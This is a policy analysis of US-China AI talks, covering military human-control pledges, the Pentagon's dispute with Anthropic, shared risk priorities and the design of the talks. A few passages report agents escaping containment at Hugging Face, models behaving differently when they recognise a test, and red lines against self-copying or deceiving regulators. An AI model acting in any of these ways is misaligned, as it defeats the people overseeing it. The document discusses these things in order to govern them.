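The same services might still favour talks as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She said that Americans who stayed away would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (reported in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese security officials could cite these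 remarks as a good reason to keep their best engineers at home. Senator Blumenthal has a similar concern about China, which he worries would use a channel to steal intellectual property.

Nobody speaks openly for the armed forces or the intelligence services in the talks. Their influence probably comes earlier, when officials decide who may attend and what participants may disclose.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

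According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). The Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point about nuclear weapons.

Reaching the agreement took what CNAS calls "a year of grinding diplomacy", which seems long for a policy that required little of either side. The United States had already committed in its 2022 nuclear review to keeping a human "in the loop", but China had been reluctant to say anything similar. In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on human control of nuclear weapons, which China did not sign, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling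 nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 of the 100 countries present did sign, and that the White House had earlier disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment.

Two months later Xi accepted a similar sentence in a meeting with Biden in Lima. The Seoul text called for human involvement in "all actions" bearing on the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima statement covered only the decision to use them. The Lima wording would allow a military to let AI interpret early-warning data or propose targets, as long as a person gave the final order. This narrower wording may have been easier for the PLA to accept. Xi may also have preferred to make a promise to an American president rather than join a text that other countries had drafted. Neither government has explained the change.

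The statement also left out how to put it into practice. Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, but in May 2026 CNAS was still recommending that experts meet to "hammer out" what implementation would involve.

### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Bessent described the second understanding in more than one way on CNBC on 20 November 2026. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A little later he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be *launched* without a human being involved.

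These would be very different limits. Both navies have ship-defence guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person may be too slow to react. A rule covering any military decision would forbid these guns, while a rule covering only the launch of major operations would allow them, and would also allow a commander to start an attack and leave drones to choose their own targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean much less than a person approving every shot. The Pentagon could therefore accept the narrower rule, on major operations, more easily.

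Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains none of the three. It includes only Xi's general call for human control of AI, with no reference to armed forces. The Business Times reported that he had made the same call at the White House in September, so it is not evidence of a new promise in November.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or the launch of major operations |
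| Known preparation | About a year of diplomacy | None made public |
| American account | White House statement | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese account | Repeats the point about nuclear weapons | Human control of AI in general; nothing on military decisions |

China's silence is more noticeable because Beijing does publish military understandings with Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which the PLA's English-language news site carried after the September summit, says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Beijing could have announced the Shenzhen understanding in the same way, and the public record doesn't show why it didn't. Perhaps Xi agreed to a limit but did not want to publish it before the PLA had studied it. He may instead have repeated his general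 phrase about human control, which the Americans took to include military decisions. Or Bessent may have overstated a friendly conversation.

### Who negotiated it and who would carry it out

The Treasury has no authority over weapons, and the Reuters and Xinhua reports from Shenzhen mention no defence official from either country. The shifting wording suggests that officers did not prepare the subject beforehand, since military lawyers usually argue for a long time over a word like "major". Most likely, the two presidents reached the understanding in conversation and Bessent, who had been handling AI for Trump and was giving interviews about the trip, passed it on.

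The understanding between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI still has some value, because Trump is commander-in-chief and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, so each can give orders to his armed forces without asking another department. Hegseth and the commission would have to turn the understanding into instructions, but neither has published any. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. Trump would probably resist a formal international rule. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his opposition to global regulation on the day he met Xi.

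The militaries have their own representatives for routine contact. In December 2025 Alvaro Smith, a deputy assistant secretary, met Major General Ye Jiang of the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation in Washington for annual policy talks. According to the Department of War, Smith supported wider communication between the two militaries to help prevent and calm crises. He and Ye would be natural choices to discuss what Bessent announced, though both would need instructions from much more senior officials. China's defence minister is a less obvious choice than his title suggests, because he handles foreign contacts and does not command the troops.

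### The call China did not take

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government said the balloon was spying, while the Chinese government said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two governments had set up for crises. Kimmel writes that the PLA did not connect the call. China's Defence Ministry said a few days later that the shoot-down had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

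The equipment worked, but the Chinese side had little reason to answer, because that would have meant listening to an American explanation of an act that Beijing was condemning. An officer also could not safely decide to answer on his own. Until the leadership had settled its position, anything he said might have contradicted it, and staying silent carried little personal risk.

China has also cut off military contact in protest, as when it suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beijing has been most inclined to close lines of communication when relations are at their worst, which is when American officials tend to want them most. The AI incident channel announced in September could fail in the same way. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned and hit an American ship, the Chinese officer on duty would need permission to admit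 a fault before anyone in Beijing had decided whether to admit it. An American officer might also hesitate if explaining an accident meant revealing how a secret system worked.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American security officials and labs can want different limits on the military use of AI, as Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon showed. The company's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

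Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

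Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth's department argues that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. The two sides have each won in court, under different laws:

- **California, August 2026.** Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", in words that Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, quotes. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.
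- **Washington, 25 September 2026.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority read a 2018 procurement law as covering a supplier's power to change how its product works, whatever its motives.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the petition and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", the news site DefenseScoop reported (Vincent, 2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Reports up to early December give no decision, so the appeals ruling and the designation it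 upheld still stand.

The administration punished Anthropic for restricting autonomous weapons, then announced a restriction of its own with China. These positions are consistent if the Pentagon's main concern is who applies the limit. Bessent's understanding would let American commanders decide for themselves whether a human was sufficiently involved, while Anthropic's contract gave a supplier a say. The Pentagon will not accept conditions from an American company, so it is very unlikely to accept checks by Chinese officers.

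Anthropic might welcome a joint limit with China, since it would no longer lose military business to competitors that set fewer conditions. But it cannot block a weaker limit. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A Chinese lab would find it even harder to refuse the PLA, and much harder to take the dispute to court.

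## On which subjects do these interests leave room for agreement?

The American and Chinese governments have the most room to agree on subjects where protecting one country also protects the other. Neither wants an AI model to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and banks in both countries run software with the same flaws. But cooperation usually requires an agency or company to disclose information, which it may have good reasons to refuse to do. Two studies have looked for promising subjects, one by comparing documents and the other by polling experts.

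### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They left out international declarations to see how each country presents its priorities at home. Bilingual researchers went through each document line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method involved. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion.

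They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of it pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cyber security | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
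| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure rules; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are mostly on matters that each country can handle alone. China, for example, can make a chatbot more reliable without US help. There is only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, the subject closest to the purpose of the SI Dialogue. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend leaving reliability to technical standards bodies and using official talks for security tests and for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

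Similar wording can also hide different concerns. Both countries' documents mention chemical dangers, for example, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research body, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese tester might therefore check whether a model refuses a forbidden question, while an American tester might check whether its answer would work.

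Both countries also want to prevent the theft of trained models. But the likely thieves of an American lab's models include Chinese ones, so this shared worry is partly a reason for the two countries to keep secrets from each other.

Translation adds to the problem. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) reports that participants in the unofficial dialogue warned that the word does not match American usage. Kimmel points out that Xi's calls for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

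The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how consistently they labelled passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, and many were from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The material is also out of date. Chinese standards writers now pay much more attention to catastrophic risks, for example in Framework 3.0, while the Trump administration has largely stopped talking about AI "safety". Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

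### What two groups of experts expected

Before the September summit, Kimmel, the former American diplomat, polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make real progress, and on value, meaning the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

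Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated the feasibility of only two subjects above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already issued a statement, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The people from unofficial talks were more hopeful on nearly every subject and considered the problems more urgent.

Four subjects led the combined ranking of feasibility and value:

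- the risk that current or upcoming models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Software repair is not among these top-ranked subjects, although the former officials considered it one of the two most achievable. The same officials rated the three top-ranked subjects other than nuclear risk below 50 per cent for feasibility. A negotiator who needs a quick result would therefore choose differently from one who wants to reduce the most danger.

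How the scores are combined can also change the ranking. In an invented example, one subject gets 3 for both feasibility and value, while another gets 1.5 for feasibility and 5 for value. Adding the scores puts the second subject ahead, 6.5 to 6, but multiplying them puts the first ahead, 9 to 7.5. Multiplying makes more sense if feasibility is a probability, because a valuable agreement is worth little if it will almost certainly fail.

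Thirteen people are too few for small differences to mean much. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by about 0.3 points. Kimmel writes that the two leading subjects only just passed 50 per cent. He recruited the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals. Neither group could state the Chinese government's view. Kimmel also took some of his subjects from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent, and their shared interest in non-state actors is weaker evidence than it might seem.

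### Four subjects and the interests behind them

Neither study examined which agencies or companies would have to give something up. The table lists them for four subjects, though most of its entries are inferences from the participants' tasks and business. Tests for biological and chemical dangers look the most promising of the four, because neither government has a legitimate reason to want AI to help people cause such harm, and the two could agree on much without exchanging secrets.

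| Subject | Who gains | Who must reveal something | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Both governments; banks; victims of fraud | Labs, about how they screen users and guard their models; police, about suspects | Open-weight developers; either government, over who counts as a terrorist |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The public in both countries | Labs and testers, about methods and results | Labs that do not run such tests; officials who guard dangerous knowledge |
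| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Banks, hospitals and other software users | Whoever finds a flaw | Intelligence services |
| Loss of human control | The public; labs that learn from others' failures | Labs whose models have escaped or misbehaved | Officials and companies that fear limits on development |

### Terrorists and criminals

Bessent made non-state actors the main American concern in May, and some Chinese scholars are happy to begin there. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) calls preventing misuse the area most likely to produce early results. It proposes joint work against terrorists, international crime groups and AI-driven fraud, and suggests making the two countries' watermarks for AI-generated content compatible. Fraud may be the easiest of these to address because both governments already want to catch the people responsible.

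Washington and Beijing will find it harder to agree on who else belongs on the list of non-state actors. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that Beijing considers terrorist, from one of its terrorism lists, and Beijing protested. American prosecutors have accused private Chinese hackers of working for the Chinese state, which makes them awkward to classify as non-state actors.

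The two governments could easily announce a shared aim of keeping AI models from criminals, then find that they disagree about every serious way to achieve it. Labs protect their models by screening customers and securing the trained parameters, and they will not want to show a foreign government where those defences are weak. Any strict rule would fall mainly on open-weight developers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has already warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and civilian AI as threats, according to aisafetychina.

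### Biological and chemical weapons

China and the United States both belong to the treaties that ban biological weapons. A disease created with the help of an AI model could spread to either country, no matter which company built the model, so each country has a direct interest in how well the other's labs test their models.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the governments could first agree on which dangers developers must test for and which results should count as crossing a red line. A lab could then report whether its model had crossed the line without revealing the test questions, which would respect the limit Singer wants on sharing specialist knowledge. But the other government would have to accept a result it could not reproduce, and a lab could pass by setting itself an easy test. The two sides would therefore need to compare methods closely enough to tell a hard test from an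 easy one.

Chinese official interest has been uneven. In a 2024 safety standard, the standards committee TC260 mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but it removed the mention from a later draft, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

Singer also wants better physical security at biological laboratories worldwide. That is sensible, but it could revive the two governments' quarrel over the origins of Covid-19. They would probably get further by limiting the talks to AI models at first.

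### Cyberattacks

Agreements on cyberattacks can involve repairing software or promising not to attack. Repairs are easier to check than promises because programmers in both countries use much of the same open-source code, and either government can inspect a corrected version once someone publishes it.

The difficulty comes before publication, because whoever finds the flaw must tell someone, and under China's reporting rules, the information might reach its security ministry. An American company could avoid this by sending the correction straight to the volunteers who maintain the code, which requires no agreement with Beijing. A joint statement would help only if it made repairs faster or discouraged each country's intelligence services from using a flaw before it is repaired. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help but says the work itself requires close cooperation.

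Promises of restraint are more ambitious. The experts convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. The Tsinghua CISS commentary proposes that the governments define which infrastructure deserves protection and draw up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable acts.

The two governments made a similar promise in 2015, when they said they would not knowingly support the theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving their companies a commercial advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge "intent", Kimmel writes, and the agreement was short-lived. A ban on attacking power stations would at least avoid arguments about motive, but the victim would still have to show who was responsible. Intelligence services would also resist a list that put useful targets off limits.

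### Loss of human control

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese officials take loss of control over AI seriously enough to negotiate on it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, found that regulators still focused mainly on political content. It concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction and that joint action against "bad actors" in cyber, biology and chemistry had better prospects.

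A fair amount of evidence counts against Asia Society's view. A CAICT report from November 2025 counted "alignment resistance" among its frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that outside analysts link to the security ministry, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay also appeared after Asia Society's report. The warnings have become stronger, though Asia Society may still be right about regulators' daily work, since China's compulsory tests mostly concern content.

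The July incident at Hugging Face is the best argument for including the subject. The Tsinghua CISS commentary cites reports that defenders contained the OpenAI agents with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which would mean that Chinese technology helped to stop an American company's failure.

Trump would resist limits on development, as would any Chinese lab that expected to remain in second place. Exchanges about methods would be much less demanding, because neither government would have to accept a binding limit. At a Brookings event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggested discussing how to build test environments that models cannot escape and how to evaluate models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

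If a Chinese lab builds a more secure test environment, Americans are safer too, because an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere. Sharing secure testing methods might let the lab experiment more boldly and catch up sooner, but these methods do much less than chips or training data to make a model more capable.

Labs would still have to describe some of their failures. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information and incidents that are already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more cautious. He said arms control was the wrong model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred to discuss standards and principles.

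Politics could disrupt any of these plans. The Tsinghua CISS commentary describes mistrust as a bigger obstacle than the technical problems and asks governments not to impose new technology restrictions before a dialogue. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite that week's new chip rule, so restrictions do not always prevent talks, but they may still make engineers and companies less willing to share anything useful.

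### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Many of these proposals came out of unofficial talks. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at universities and think tanks. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West. R. David Edelman, an American interviewed by Brookings, has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years.

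Unofficial dialogues mostly produce joint statements and recommendations. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists, issued a statement from Ditchley in Britain calling for coordinated global action. A later statement from Beijing proposed red lines for AI systems, including that they not copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue, which had reached its eighth round by October 2025, recommended official talks on testing methods that work in both countries, which they considered more realistic than uniform standards. They also proposed that leading labs and safety experts hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, protected from political pressure.

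The participants who shape these texts have interests too. After the Geneva talks of 2024, Xu and Sun complained in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that most people at unofficial AI dialogues worked in foreign policy or military affairs and that few came from science or industry. The National Committee's dialogue did include industry. Its Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association and the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, and the agreed text includes a recommendation for a process to remove companies from control lists. A policymaker should read that recommendation partly as a request from people whose industry would benefit.

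Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quotes a complaint that it is increasingly difficult to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI.

Ideas reach governments through personal contacts, published texts and Track 1.5 meetings between officials and outside experts. Former officials are useful because they know their successors. Fu Ying, once a Chinese vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. The National Committee's participants wanted a formal link between unofficial and official talks during 2026, but neither government has announced one. Kimmel suggests Washington also ask for public comments on the AI agenda, as it did for the new trade board.

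It is hard to show that any of this changes policy. Bessent's offer to compare testing practices, in his November speech to the National Committee, resembled what the committee's dialogue had recommended a year earlier. But Singer and others had made similar proposals, and Mythos gave officials their own reasons to care about testing. Unofficial talks probably gave officials a worked-out idea to use once they wanted one. Chan stressed at Brookings that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before much can happen.

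### Why the unofficial participants are more hopeful

The people from unofficial talks may be more optimistic because they know more about AI, or because nobody will blame them if a deal fails, but neither reason fully explains the difference. Kimmel's former officials no longer bear responsibility for a deal either, though when they did, they saw China suspend talks over Taiwan and leave a crisis call unanswered.

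The unofficial participants' ratings deserve more weight on value, and the former officials' ratings more weight on feasibility, because the two groups know different things. Someone who regularly discusses model tests with Chinese scientists can judge well how dangerous a capability is and whether engineers could agree on a way to measure it. A former negotiator can better judge whether the two governments would approve the result.

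The gap is probably wider because people who lose faith in unofficial talks stop attending, and those who stay mostly meet Chinese scholars who favour cooperation. The former officials may be too pessimistic because much of their experience predates models that can find serious software flaws or attack other companies. These capabilities have given both governments more to gain from talking.

Events since the poll partly support each group. The governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel, which is more than a pessimist might have expected. In October, Chan thought the November meeting could also establish a structured, continuing dialogue, but no public account shows that it did.

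## How does the map change the design of the talks?

Much of a negotiation's result depends on choices governments make before the first meeting about who attends, what they discuss and in what order. David Lax and James Sebenius, who advise companies on difficult deals, call these choices the "setup". *3-D Negotiation Strategy*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes the setup as the third part of their method, after tactics at the table and the design of the deal. To get the setup right, a negotiator also needs to know what each side can do if it walks away.

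Sebenius plans the setup of a negotiation by working backwards. The negotiator starts with the deal he wants and asks whose consent it needs, then who could persuade or obstruct each of those people, and continues until he reaches somebody he can speak to now. *Map Backward to Craft a 3-D Strategy*, a chapter of Lax and Sebenius's book, places this planning after the negotiator has mapped the parties, their interests and their "no-deal options".

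An American who wants Chinese companies to run a new safety test, for example, needs the Cyberspace Administration to enforce it. That agency should therefore hear about the test well before Vice-Premier He Lifeng agrees to anything. If the talks fail, each government can go on regulating its own companies much as before, so neither will concede much to keep them going. Arrangements that require little of the agencies at first are more likely to survive a bad month in US-China relations.

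### Who should lead

Economic officials now lead the talks. Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, and Bessent said in November that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But their staffs do not test models or regulate AI companies, nor do the diplomats who could replace them.

Asia Society thinks the Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it, rather than institutions with technical skill and authority over models. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute survived the same change of president under a new name, CAISI, while the State Department envoy's post disappeared, which supports this view. But a new president can close any channel he dislikes, whoever runs it.

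MacCarthy and Schonander asked for technical experts alongside senior officials partly because of a rumour that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, would lead the Chinese side. Cai could promise more than any minister, but Paul Triolo, whom they quote, warned that political authority would help only if both sides also brought people who know AI, cyber security and the work of the labs. Leaders of Cai's rank also have little time, and both governments would feel obliged to present each of their meetings as a success.

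Washington cannot appoint the Chinese delegation, which limits what any American map can achieve, but it can choose its own delegates and name them early. If it names a model tester, the Chinese Foreign Ministry has to find someone who can talk to that person or accept that its side will follow less of the discussion. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate model testing in a smaller, stronger group of institutions. Beijing can apply the same pressure by sending a senior Party official and waiting to see whom Trump sends.

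### Trade channel, security channel or a separate one

Keeping AI in the trade talks takes no work to set up, and the two leaders already know each other, but it ties AI to the trade calendar. The Washington summit ended with a two-month extension of the trade truce (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*), so the presidents have to settle tariffs again this winter. A quarrel over soybeans could then lead one side to cancel a meeting on model tests.

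A security channel would bring in people whose job is to think about accidents and escalation. Since 1998, the two militaries have had an agreement to discuss incidents at sea. But China suspended those meetings and other contacts over Taiwan in 2022, and the meetings did not resume until 2024.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a separate body that borrows the maritime agreement's format. It would have a coordinating group above several subgroups, with technical officials, industry representatives and cyber specialists. The body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents and review them afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides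 see some practical value. The 2022–24 gap shows that these conditions help a channel recover after a crisis more than they protect it during one.

Kimmel would start smaller, with a working group on one or two subjects that begins with easy information sharing and takes on harder work later. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years. It imagines expert bodies comparing tests under the supervision of diplomats and security officials, along with modest confidence-building measures on subjects such as biosecurity. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines such measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. She places the September announcements in this category because they include no verification or enforcement.

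Analysts disagree more sharply about what the channel is for. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of methods with no reciprocal action, and they rule out even shared norms as a goal. Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, model theft and military escalation. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Asia Society hopes the talks will eventually produce results that both countries can enforce.

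The aim of the talks affects who has to attend. Model testers could run an exchange of methods largely by themselves, but negotiating red lines on military escalation would also require military officers, lawyers and probably the presidents. A separate channel sponsored by Bessent and He, with technical deputies doing most of the work, would suit an exchange of methods now and leave open the option of discussing red lines later. It would also put the AI talks on their own schedule, so testers could meet even while the trade teams were arguing.

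### Staffing the working groups

Asia Society divides the work of governing advanced AI into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation. No agency in either country covers all five. It is more practical for an organiser to decide which functions a particular group needs and invite one agency for each than to invite everyone.

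Choosing participants is difficult in cyber security. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about AI and hacking, but Asia Society advises against bringing it into the first sessions, before the subjects are clear. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, would be an easier choice, and its natural counterpart would be China's cyber-response centre, CNCERT. The more powerful intelligence services would be absent but could still object at home to whatever their colleagues had agreed, so each government would need to consult them beforehand.

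CAISI publishes critical assessments of Chinese models, which Asia Society considers politically awkward in a formal counterpart. Having CAISI's testers take part under an American diplomat would let the talks draw on their knowledge without making them speak for the government.

Staff lists also go out of date. CAISI got a new head in April, whereas when Asia Society profiled the Cyberspace Administration, Zhuang Rongwen had led it since 2018. A group that depended on personal trust between people in those two offices would have had to rebuild it with the new American head. It is safer to assign each seat to an office, appoint a deputy from the career staff and keep a shared written record, though none of this helps if a government abolishes the office.

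### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Singer rejects any deal in which the United States eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He argues that both countries share the danger because criminals anywhere can misuse a model from either one. If China needs good tests for its own protection, Washington should not have to ease chip controls to get them. Offering concessions might also teach Beijing to hold back on safety until it received a better offer. Domino Theory reports that McGuire believes China already sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions.

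Chinese objections to separating AI safety from chip controls date back at least to the Geneva meeting. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written a few months later, Karman Lucero reports that many Chinese experts considered the American approach disingenuous, or a way of locking China into second place. They saw the dangers of AI as abstract and distant, while chip controls were already hurting Chinese industry. On this view, in a dialogue limited to safety, China would be helping with America's main concern without being able to discuss its own.

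That case is weaker than it was in 2024. Chinese official texts now treat loss of control and weapons misuse as serious dangers, so a safety dialogue offers Beijing something it says it wants. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh think that roughly equal concern about the risks is the best protection against demands for concessions, because neither government then gains by withholding participation to extract them.

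Others, like Triolo, are less worried about what Washington might concede than about tighter controls spoiling the talks. Sebastian Mallaby, who would trade the controls for a safety pact, calls them "an act of aggression" and notes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. McGuire answers that even escalating the controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite a new chip rule, which supports his view so far. But the damage Triolo predicts would show up among testers and engineers, and the public knows almost nothing about their contacts.

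The direct exchange of chips for safety that Mallaby suggests would also be hard to enforce, which makes it less attractive to both sides than it first appears. Washington cannot take back chips after delivery, but the Cyberspace Administration could relax a test the following year. The United States could offer licences that expire if China stops testing, but Beijing distrusts a supply that Washington can cut off.

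Keeping the subjects apart is the better choice for a working group on safety, and Kimmel, MacCarthy and Schonander all recommend it. Kimmel points out that officials already discuss export controls in economic channels. But Bessent and He lead those channels too, so the separation would be limited in practice. They could schedule the subjects on different days and send different staff, but each would still remember what the other had refused in the earlier talks.

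China would then need some other reason to take part. The United States could offer it equal status without giving up much. Washington could offer joint chairs, alternate the venue and write definitions with Beijing, which would meet Cai Cuihong's objection to rules defined by the United States alone. AI Safety in China reports that her list of suitable subjects includes AI-enabled fraud, attacks on critical infrastructure and early warning, all of which an American delegation could accept.

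### How companies and outside experts can advise

The labs know their models best, but they also have products to protect. Singer wants officials to consult the labs. Godek and Elmgren would go further and seat industry representatives in the subgroups. That would speed up technical answers, but companies in the subgroups would also learn what their government will concede and what their rivals can do. It would be safer for companies to brief officials before each session and answer questions during it, while only officials drafted the text.

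Chinese companies are less free than American ones to give frank advice. Lucero writes that few Chinese technology executives have dared to contradict national policy since the government's crackdown on the industry in 2021 and 2022. An engineer from Alibaba could explain how the company tests a model, but would be unlikely to tell Americans that a Chinese rule does not work. An American executive might say that about an American rule, though partly as lobbying.

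Kimmel proposes a call for public comments, modelled on the one for the US-China Board of Trade, so that anyone with relevant knowledge could contribute to the American side. He would ask which safety efforts will be less effective without the other government, what early signs of danger appear in the latest open-weight models, and which practices industry would support. He calls this an early and easy win.

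A public comment process would be easy to organise and would bring in universities and small companies that never get a meeting at the Treasury. But Chinese officials could read the replies too, and no lab would describe an embarrassing failure in them. US officials would need to offer a confidential way to submit sensitive evidence as well. They would also have to publish some account of how they used the comments, or the larger labs would reasonably conclude that private lobbying works better.

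Unofficial experts can try out ideas that would commit a government if an official proposed them. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three Americans visited China in the spring of 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI and made clear that they did not represent Washington. Security experts in another dialogue, which helps inform official discussions, warned in September that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with nuclear command was an attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). These experts can now give both governments a worked scenario without either government having to explain where the idea came from.

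Gathering all this advice takes time, and every extra participant could leak or object. Xu and Sun complain that scientists were missing from earlier dialogues, which is a reason to consult scientists, but not all of them need to attend every session. A working group could keep six or eight permanent members and call in specialists for a single session.

### Who has to approve the result

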